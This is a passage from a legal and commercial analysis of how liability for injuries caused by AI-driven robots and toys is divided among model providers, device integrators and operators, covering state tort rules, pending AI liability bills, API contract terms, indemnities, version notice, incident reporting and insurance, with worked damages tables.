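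If the integrator is bankrupt, the amount the worker can collect from the model provider depends heavily on the state. Suppose a jury divides fault as in *Webb*, with 49% for the integrator, 18% for the model provider and 33% for other companies, and only the provider has any money. In an ordinary negligence case, the rules would work roughly like this:

| State | What the model provider pays |
|---|---|
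| Maryland | The whole loss |
| California | All the financial losses, such as medical bills and wages, but only 18% of the compensation for pain and suffering |
| Texas | 18%, because only a defendant more than 50% responsible has to cover the others |
| Florida | 18% |

Maryland keeps traditional joint and several liability, which resembles the EU rule. A provider that pays the full damages can try to recover the other defendants' shares, but a claim against a bankrupt company may be worth nothing. In Florida, the worker bears the risk that a liable company can't pay its share.

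How much a provider owes can also depend on the kind of claim. California courts generally don't divide strict liability among companies in the supply chain of a single defective product, so a provider that supplied a defective planner could owe the whole loss. This gives the worker's lawyer a good reason to argue that the model is a product.

Workers' compensation makes the problem worse in states that divide liability strictly by share of fault. In Florida and Michigan, a jury can assign part of the fault to an employer that the worker can't sue. If the jury decides that the logistics company was 60% responsible for the injury, the worker can recover only 40% of the loss from the suppliers, plus whatever workers' compensation pays. The suppliers therefore have an incentive to blame the logistics company.

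### Laws and bills that would change the split

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Neither the model provider nor the integrator can tell a jury that the planner acted by itself. Both companies can still argue that they didn't cause the injury, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that others, including each other, share the fault. The law therefore has only a modest effect on how liability is split between them.

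The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. A company that deploys a system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict contracts that limit a developer's liability. Congress hadn't passed it by August 2026, when Axios described federal AI legislation as slow and named a law on intimate images as the main federal AI law so far.

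The most detailed plan for dividing liability is the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from July 2026. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wrote it for state legislatures, and it has no legal force unless one enacts it. Under the bill:

- A frontier model is a product even if the developer only hosts it, and harmful outputs count as part of that product.
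- The developer is the manufacturer unless it proves that someone else's substantial alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning and standing instructions don't count.
- Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct helped cause the harm are jointly and severally liable if the model was defective.
- Courts divide the cost according to each company's contribution to the harm and the defect, its access to information and how closely its actions were connected to the injury.
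- A contract can't make other companies cover the developer's liability under the bill.

A "frontier" model must work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing death or serious harm without human control. It doesn't have to be among the most powerful models. A general planner would probably qualify, but a small model that only moves one kind of arm might not.

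The bill would largely remove the need to prove substantial participation. An injured worker could recover full damages from the developer of a defective planner, even if the developer didn't know the robot existed. The developer would have to keep records of its tests for at least six years, and a court could infer facts against the developer if those records were missing. These rules would help injured workers recover damages when another responsible company is bankrupt, and would make their claims easier to prove.

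The best argument against the bill is the old argument for the component parts doctrine. In *Davis*, the Tennessee Supreme Court quoted judges who feared that suppliers would have to hire experts to check every customer's machine, and thought the cost and "stifled innovation" outweighed the benefit of another defendant to sue. This concern is most serious for downloaded weights. Under the bill, a modification isn't a substantial alteration if the developer should have known that the release would enable it. A company that publishes weights knows that people will modify them in almost every way, so it could rarely use substantial alteration as a defence and might publish less as a result.

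The bill's definition of "deployer" also includes anyone who uses a frontier model, even for their own purposes. A parent who switched on the bear and left matches nearby could therefore be jointly liable with OpenAI for the child's burns. The logistics company is a deployer too, and the bill has no provision on how its liability would fit with workers' compensation. A legislature could fix both problems by limiting "deployer" to businesses and leaving workers' compensation law as it is.

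Congress could override state laws like these, along with some or all ordinary tort claims, by passing a law that clearly does so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and asked officials to draft federal legislation overriding many of them. An executive order can't abolish state tort law by itself. If Congress abolished it without creating a federal claim in its place, the worker under the shelf might be left with only workers' compensation.

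## Writing the supply agreement and handling changes after sale

When a court awards damages to an injured worker, the contract between the integrator and the model provider often determines which of them ultimately pays. An integrator that accepts a provider's standard API terms already has such a contract. It has to negotiate for anything the law doesn't guarantee, such as advance notice of a new planner.

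### What the standard terms promise

In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to enter the agreement and that doing so won't break its own corporate rules. It supplies the model "as is". In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI went further and warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. Google gives no warranty on how its robot models perform with a customer's hardware.

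OpenAI's warranty may protect the robot maker more than it seems to, because "documentation" includes whatever OpenAI provides to the customer. Suppose OpenAI told the robot maker in writing that the planner had reported 990 of 1,000 failed grasps in tests. If the planner then reported only half of its failed grasps, the robot maker could argue that OpenAI had breached the warranty. But the definition also includes what OpenAI publishes. If a system card describes the model leaving out obstacles, a planner that leaves one out arguably matches its documentation.

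Anthropic and Google Cloud (2025) also agree to comply with the laws that apply to their services. If either company withholds documentation that it owes a toy maker under the EU AI Act, it has therefore probably broken the contract too. The toy maker wouldn't recover much, because Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI all exclude indirect losses such as lost profits and cap most other claims at one year's fees. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, OpenAI's current agreement, dated 1 January 2026, keeps both limits.

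| | OpenAI (2025 version) | Anthropic | Google Cloud (2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main warranty | Services match their documentation | Authority to sign | Authority to sign; compliance with the law |
| Cap on most claims between the companies | Payments in the previous 12 months | Fees in the previous 12 months | Fees in the previous 12 months |
| Provider covers lawsuits over | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
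| Integrator covers lawsuits over | Its products, the model's inputs and outputs, and breaches of the agreement | Its inputs and breaches of usage rules | Its applications and data, and breaches of usage rules |
| Provider may end supply without a breach | Generally not during the agreed term | With 30 days' notice | With 30 days' notice |

Downloaded weights come with even less protection. Apache 2.0 disclaims warranties and nearly all liability. Both NVIDIA licences described earlier also require users to cover NVIDIA against third-party claims over their use of the model.

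### Who covers whom when an injured person sues

None of the three providers promises to cover bodily injury claims against an integrator. Their indemnity clauses, which are promises to pay for another company's losses from certain claims, cover only intellectual property claims. Google Cloud also describes its extra indemnities for generative AI as limited to intellectual property.

Even that protection may not extend to a device. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the protection for a model's outputs doesn't apply if the customer combines them with products that OpenAI didn't supply, as the maker of a talking bear does. According to Google Cloud (2026), Google's extra indemnity applied in April 2026 to generally available versions of its models, but its robot planner is still a pre-release product.

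The integrator's promises to the provider are much broader, and the cap doesn't apply to them. OpenAI's 2025 agreement made customers cover any lawsuit related to the model's outputs or to their "Customer Applications", which include products. If a toy bear told a child where the matches were and the family sued OpenAI, the toy maker would have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and damages, even though OpenAI's model had generated the sentence. The clause has no express exception for OpenAI's own fault. Californian courts have traditionally wanted clear wording before making one company pay for another's active negligence, so the toy maker could argue that the clause doesn't cover OpenAI's, but relying on that argument would be unwise.

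Anthropic's version is narrower but still risky for robot makers, because the integrator must cover lawsuits related to a violation of the usage policy, including a violation by its own customers. If the logistics company runs the robot without a qualified supervisor and somebody gets hurt, the integrator may have to pay Anthropic's losses without limit. It should therefore get a matching promise from the logistics company. The clause also covers lawsuits "related to" inputs, and since every camera image is an input, Anthropic could argue that almost any robot accident qualifies. The integrator should ask to limit this to claims that the inputs were unlawful.

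Google Cloud requires customers to cover lawsuits arising from their applications and from breaches of its ban on "High-Risk Activities". Google extended the ban to AI agents in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*. ConductAtlas also reports that Google's separate Maps terms define these as activities where a failure would reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or severe damage. If the same definition applies to the cloud terms, the warehouse robot needs a written exception.

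An exclusion in the 2025 cloud terms might help the integrator. Under it, neither side has to cover a claim to the extent that the claim arises from combining its technology with materials it didn't provide. A robot maker could argue that the accident arose from combining its robot with Google's planner. Google would reply that this reading makes the clause pointless, since every customer application combines the two. Google's reply seems stronger, but the wording is unclear enough to be worth clarifying before an accident.

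### Where an integrator can change the terms

OpenAI's 2025 agreement voids any terms that a customer prints on its own purchase order. The natural place for negotiated terms is a signed order form, which overrides the rest of the agreement and isn't affected by most later updates. A toy maker that opens an account with a credit card has no signed form, so it has to accept each update or stop using the service.

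The EU's AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for the written agreements that the AI Act requires, but the Act sets no deadline for them. Until suitable terms exist, an integrator can borrow from the model clauses that the European Commission has made available to public bodies that buy AI, last updated in March 2025. These cover subjects such as risk management and documentation, but leave liability, the hardest part of the negotiation, to the parties.

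### Permitted use, documents and testing

The integrator should describe the device exactly and get the provider to permit that specific use, such as a mobile robot that carries totes of up to 15 kilograms in aisles where people walk. The provider may prefer to rely on its general policy, because after approving a named robot it would find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the robot. In the United States, its lawyers may also worry that it would seem to have participated in the robot's design. A sentence stating that the provider has approved the use but has not reviewed the design would address much of this concern. The integrator has good reason to insist on specific permission, because otherwise an uncapped indemnity could depend on what a phrase like "High-Risk Activities" means.

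The integrator wants documentation of known failure modes and the number of trials behind each figure, as well as prompt notice of faults found later. The provider will worry that any number it gives will be treated as a warranty, and that attackers could obtain the list of weaknesses. Both concerns are reasonable, but the provider can address them by reporting its test results for a named version without promising the same results in a warehouse, and by restricting who sees the list.

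Testing access matters because standard terms can forbid the tests a toy most needs. OpenAI's 2025 agreement barred customers from bypassing safety measures, and Google bars them from attempting it. A toy maker attempts it whenever it tests whether its own teddy bear can be talked into a sexual conversation. Anthropic may suspend an account that it reasonably believes is breaking its rules, and accepts no liability for the consequences. Providers can't exempt everyone who claims to be testing, because attackers would make the same claim. A separate test account, with named staff and agreed dates, would let the toy maker run these tests without risking service to the bears it has already sold.

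The toy maker has two smaller duties to plan for. OpenAI's 2025 terms required a parent's consent before a child used its services, and Anthropic requires customers to tell users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. A three-year-old can't check facts, so the toy maker has to give that notice to the parent.

### Fixed versions and notice of change

A robot maker wants its planner to stay the same until it has tested a replacement, but the standard terms offer little help. In OpenAI's agreement, a customer that learns of an update that materially reduces functionality has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement. That may suit an office that uses a chatbot, but leaving isn't practical for a robot maker with five hundred machines in the field.

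Google Cloud promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service. But it needn't give notice if it replaces the service with a "materially similar" one, and a planner that Google considers similar may handle shelves differently. The promise also excludes pre-release products, including Gemini Robotics ER 2.0, the planner a warehouse robot would use. Google can also end the whole cloud agreement with 30 days' notice.

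Thirty days is enough to test a new planner only if everything goes well. The staged trial of blocked jobs described earlier takes ten hours, and a pilot on a few robots might take two weeks. If the new version fails, the integrator has to find another planner and repeat its tests, which could take months. It could reasonably ask for these terms:

- a named version that stays available for at least two years;
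- 12 months' notice before the provider retires it;
- 90 days in which the old and new versions both run.

Providers have good reasons to resist keeping old model versions running unchanged. Old versions tie up expensive chips, and some have faults that a provider should fix the same day rather than after 90 days' notice. For example, children might easily lead a toy bear into talking about sex. The contract can let the provider tighten filters or block a dangerous use immediately while leaving the underlying model unchanged. The chip industry already accepts a similar burden, as its standard on product changes asks suppliers to give customers 90 days' notice before shipping a changed part.

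The supply agreement needs a separate clause on suspension. Google Cloud can suspend a customer that doesn't correct a breach of its acceptable use policy within 24 hours of a request, and in some cases it can suspend immediately. The robot maker should ask the provider to warn an emergency contact first, so that staff can park the fleet. The robots still need a safe state to enter if the service stops without warning, because the provider must be able to cut off a dangerous product without waiting for a reply.

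### When the model changes

The integrator has to retest the device, since it has the hardware and, in the EU, signed the declaration of conformity. The parties can negotiate who pays. A fair split would have the integrator pay when it chooses to upgrade and the provider contribute when it retires a version early.

Whether the change reopens certification depends on what the tests find. For the robot, an integrator that planned for new versions in its original risk assessment could sort the results like this:

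| Test result | Likely consequence under the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|
| The new version stays within the limits in the risk assessment | Record the results in the technical file and switch |
| It misplaces more totes, but removing high shelves from its list of destinations controls the risk | Revise the risk assessment and instructions; probably no new conformity assessment |
| It needs a new protective device connected to the safety controller | Repeat the conformity assessment for the affected parts |
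| The integrator wants to use it for a new job, such as handing items to people | Assess the robot for that job before allowing it |

The bear's maker can keep a similar record, and will need one from August 2028 if the bear's AI counts as high-risk. The maker's tests should include long conversations and misheard speech, because both have caused failures in other toys.

Retiring a model is harder than updating it because devices outlast models. If each planner lasted two years, a robot with a ten-year life would need four replacements. When it sells the robot, the integrator should tell the logistics company how long it will support the robot and what the robot can still do without a planner, such as following fixed routes between low shelves. The integrator could also ask the provider to deposit the weights with a third party, who would release them if the service ended. A large provider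 will rarely agree, since its weights are its most valuable secret, but the maker of a small speech-recognition model might.

A toy bear may stop talking if the cloud service behind it ends. In December 2024, the US company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 robot for children, would stop working because it depended on cloud services. The company later offered software that let technically skilled owners run a replacement server. EU consumer law generally makes the shop liable for at least two years if a product depends on a continuous digital service and that service fails. A toy maker whose model contract can be ended on 30 days' notice has therefore committed to families, through the shop, to a longer period of service than its supplier has promised.

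### Who has to report an accident

The reporting rules mostly follow the device, and sometimes the employer, rather than the model.

| Accident | Who reports | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in the EU | The integrator, if the robot presents a risk | National product safety authorities | Immediately |
| Robot in the EU | The employer | National workplace authorities | Depends on the country |
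| Bear in the EU | The toy maker | Authorities where the accident happened, through the Safety Business Gateway website | Without undue delay |
| Bear with high-risk AI, from August 2028 | The AI Act provider | National authorities where the incident happened | Within 15 days, or ten after a death |
| Robot in the United States | The employer | The workplace safety regulator | Within 8 hours of a death, or 24 hours of a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye |
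| Bear in the United States | The maker, importer, distributor or retailer | The Consumer Product Safety Commission | Within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information about a dangerous defect |

The warehouse robot isn't a consumer product, so its US maker has no general federal duty to report an injury. The employer may report a falling tote without mentioning the planner, and an inspector may never learn which model was running.

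In the EU, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the rules in the table don't require the integrator to tell them about incidents, so they may not learn of some. Some US states also have rules for developers. California requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain critical incidents, but the requirement is aimed at catastrophes and loss of control, so it probably wouldn't cover a dropped tote.

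The contract should fill this gap by having each company warn the other. The integrator could agree to report an injury to the provider within 24 hours, and the provider could agree to warn the integrator just as quickly about dangerous failures in other companies' robots. Anonymous warnings would address a provider's concern about exposing other customers' secrets. A provider may also object that warnings create evidence that it knew about a fault, but this concern deserves less sympathy because keeping quiet leaves other workers exposed to the same fault. Integrators also fear that a report will get their account closed, so the contract should state that an honest report isn't by itself a reason for suspension.

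### Who holds the evidence

After an accident, the logistics company has the camera footage and training records, the integrator has the robot's logs, and the provider has the server records. Some of these may soon be deleted. Google keeps paid customers' prompts and responses only for a limited period, to detect violations and meet legal demands. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI must delete customer content within 30 days after the agreement ends, unless the law requires it to keep the data. An integrator that closes its account after an injury could therefore trigger the deletion of evidence it may need.

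The integrator should keep its own copy of each request and reply, with the time, the exact model version and any action by the safety controller. Storage needn't cost much. If each of the robot's 1,600 calls in a shift includes a 200-kilobyte image, a year of 250 shifts produces about 80 gigabytes. The AI Act provider must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for lawsuits, because an injured person in the EU generally has three years to claim.

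The contract should also require the model provider to preserve its records on request and to keep the model version that was running at the time of an incident available for tests. From August 2028, a toy maker that counts as the provider of a high-risk bear under the AI Act must inform the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The toy maker can't comply if the model provider replaces the model before the authorities have been informed. Where trade secrets are at stake, an independent expert could run the tests.

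The bear's maker can't store everything so freely, because its logs contain small children's voices. It could keep the version name and the filter results for years, delete ordinary conversations quickly, and save a full transcript only when a parent reports a problem. The maker would lose some evidence of faults nobody noticed, but keeping a permanent archive of children's conversations seems worse.

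### A two-million-dollar injury

Suppose a tote falls from a high shelf and causes a loss of $2,000,000. A court attributes 60% of the fault ($1,200,000) to the integrator, 25% ($500,000) to the model provider and 15% ($300,000) to the operator, the logistics company. The integrator paid the provider $40,000 in fees over the previous year.

The calculation assumes that the integrator and the provider are both liable, that the injured person did nothing wrong, and that the cap is valid and applies to recourse claims between the companies. It also assumes that an insolvent company pays nothing, and it ignores interest and legal costs. In the first table, the operator is liable too, for example because the injured person is a visiting lorry driver and not its employee.

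| Operator can be liable | Integrator bears | Provider bears | Operator bears | Injured person loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability, no cap | $1,200,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Same, integrator pays first, cap applies | $1,660,000 | $40,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Same, provider pays first, cap applies | $40,000 | $1,660,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Same, provider pays first and has an uncapped indemnity | $1,700,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $0 |
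| Several liability | $1,200,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several liability, insolvent integrator | $0 | $1,250,000 | $750,000 | $0 |
| Several liability, insolvent integrator | $0 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $1,200,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the full damages from the integrator. The integrator then recovers $300,000 from the operator, but the cap limits its recovery from the provider to $40,000 of the provider's $500,000 share. The integrator bears the remaining $460,000 of that share.

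The cap can also work against the provider, because all three companies' standard terms limit both sides' liability. If the injured person collects from the provider first, the provider can recover only $40,000 from the integrator, even though the integrator was mostly at fault. How much each company pays then depends on which one the injured person's lawyer happened to pursue. Providers avoid this result through the uncapped indemnity, so that clause may matter more to the integrator than the cap does.

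Under several liability, each company pays its own share directly to the injured person. The contract's cap doesn't reduce the provider's payment, because the injured person never agreed to it. A provider with a capped contract could therefore pay $500,000 under several liability but only $40,000 under joint and several liability, although the joint rule sounds harsher. An uncapped indemnity from the integrator would still let the provider recover the $500,000.

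The table's figures for an insolvent integrator are based on the assumption that the law divides its unpaid share between the provider and the operator in proportion to their fault, 25 to 15. Some laws might instead leave the whole shortfall with whichever company paid first. The cap doesn't protect the provider here either, because neither the operator nor the injured person signed the contract.

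The result changes if the injured person works for the operator in a US state where workers' compensation protects the employer from both the worker's lawsuit and the other companies' recourse claims:

| Operator is immune | Integrator bears | Provider bears | Worker loses before workers' compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability, no cap | $1,411,765 | $588,235 | $0 |
| Same, integrator pays first, cap applies | $1,960,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
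| Several liability, with fault assigned to the employer | $1,200,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several liability, insolvent integrator | $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Several liability, insolvent integrator | $0 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |

The top row divides the employer's share between the other two companies in proportion to their fault, 60 to 25. In the EU, where liability is joint and several, national law determines whether the two companies can recover anything from the employer.

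### Raising the cap

The integrator would do best to ask for a separate, higher cap on the provider's liability for bodily injury. A cap of ten times the annual fees, or $400,000, would still be less than the provider's share in the first table, but a fixed cap of $2,000,000 would cover that share in every case above. The integrator should also ask to exclude injuries caused by a defective model from the indemnity it gives the provider, so that it doesn't have to reimburse the provider for the provider's own mistakes.

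A provider can fairly answer that it earns very little from this customer. If a fifth of the $40,000 were profit, a single $500,000 payment would equal more than 60 years of that profit. The provider also can't see the aisles or check the shelf sensors.

But a provider has many customers and can spread the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that one robot maker in a hundred has such an accident every ten years. The provider's expected cost is then $500 a year per customer, or 1.25% of the fees, which it could add to the price. However, accidents may not be independent, since a bad update could make every robot on the same planner misplace totes in the same week. That is a reason to limit the total the provider pays across all customers, but hardly a reason to cap its liability at one year's fees when its own model caused the injury.

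OpenAI's 2025 agreement already lifts the liability cap for gross negligence. An integrator that can't get a higher cap might ask to add specific failures to that exception, such as changing a fixed model version without notice or withholding a known dangerous fault. The provider can avoid both failures, so it has less reason to refuse.

### Insurance

An integrator's ordinary liability policy may not cover injuries involving the robot's planner. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies. Many policies also restrict cover for liability that a company takes on by contract. Before signing the supply agreement, the integrator should show its insurer the indemnity it would give the model provider and get written confirmation that the policy covers injuries involving the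 planner.

An insurer that pays for an injury normally takes over the integrator's claims against others, so a liability cap or waiver in the API terms reduces what the insurer can recover. If the integrator hides those terms, the insurer may dispute the integrator's insurance claim.

A large model provider is unlikely to buy special insurance for a customer that pays $40,000 a year, and it can usually pay a $500,000 judgment anyway. The integrator should focus on getting proof of insurance from its small suppliers, such as a start-up that provides speech recognition.

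The logistics company should ask the same of the integrator. A $2,000,000 policy that covered the accident would normally still pay if the integrator went bankrupt. In the first table, the operator would then pay only its own $300,000 share instead of $750,000. The cover has to last as long as the robots do. Some policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, so if a robot maker closes in 2030, there may be no cover for a tote that falls in 2032.
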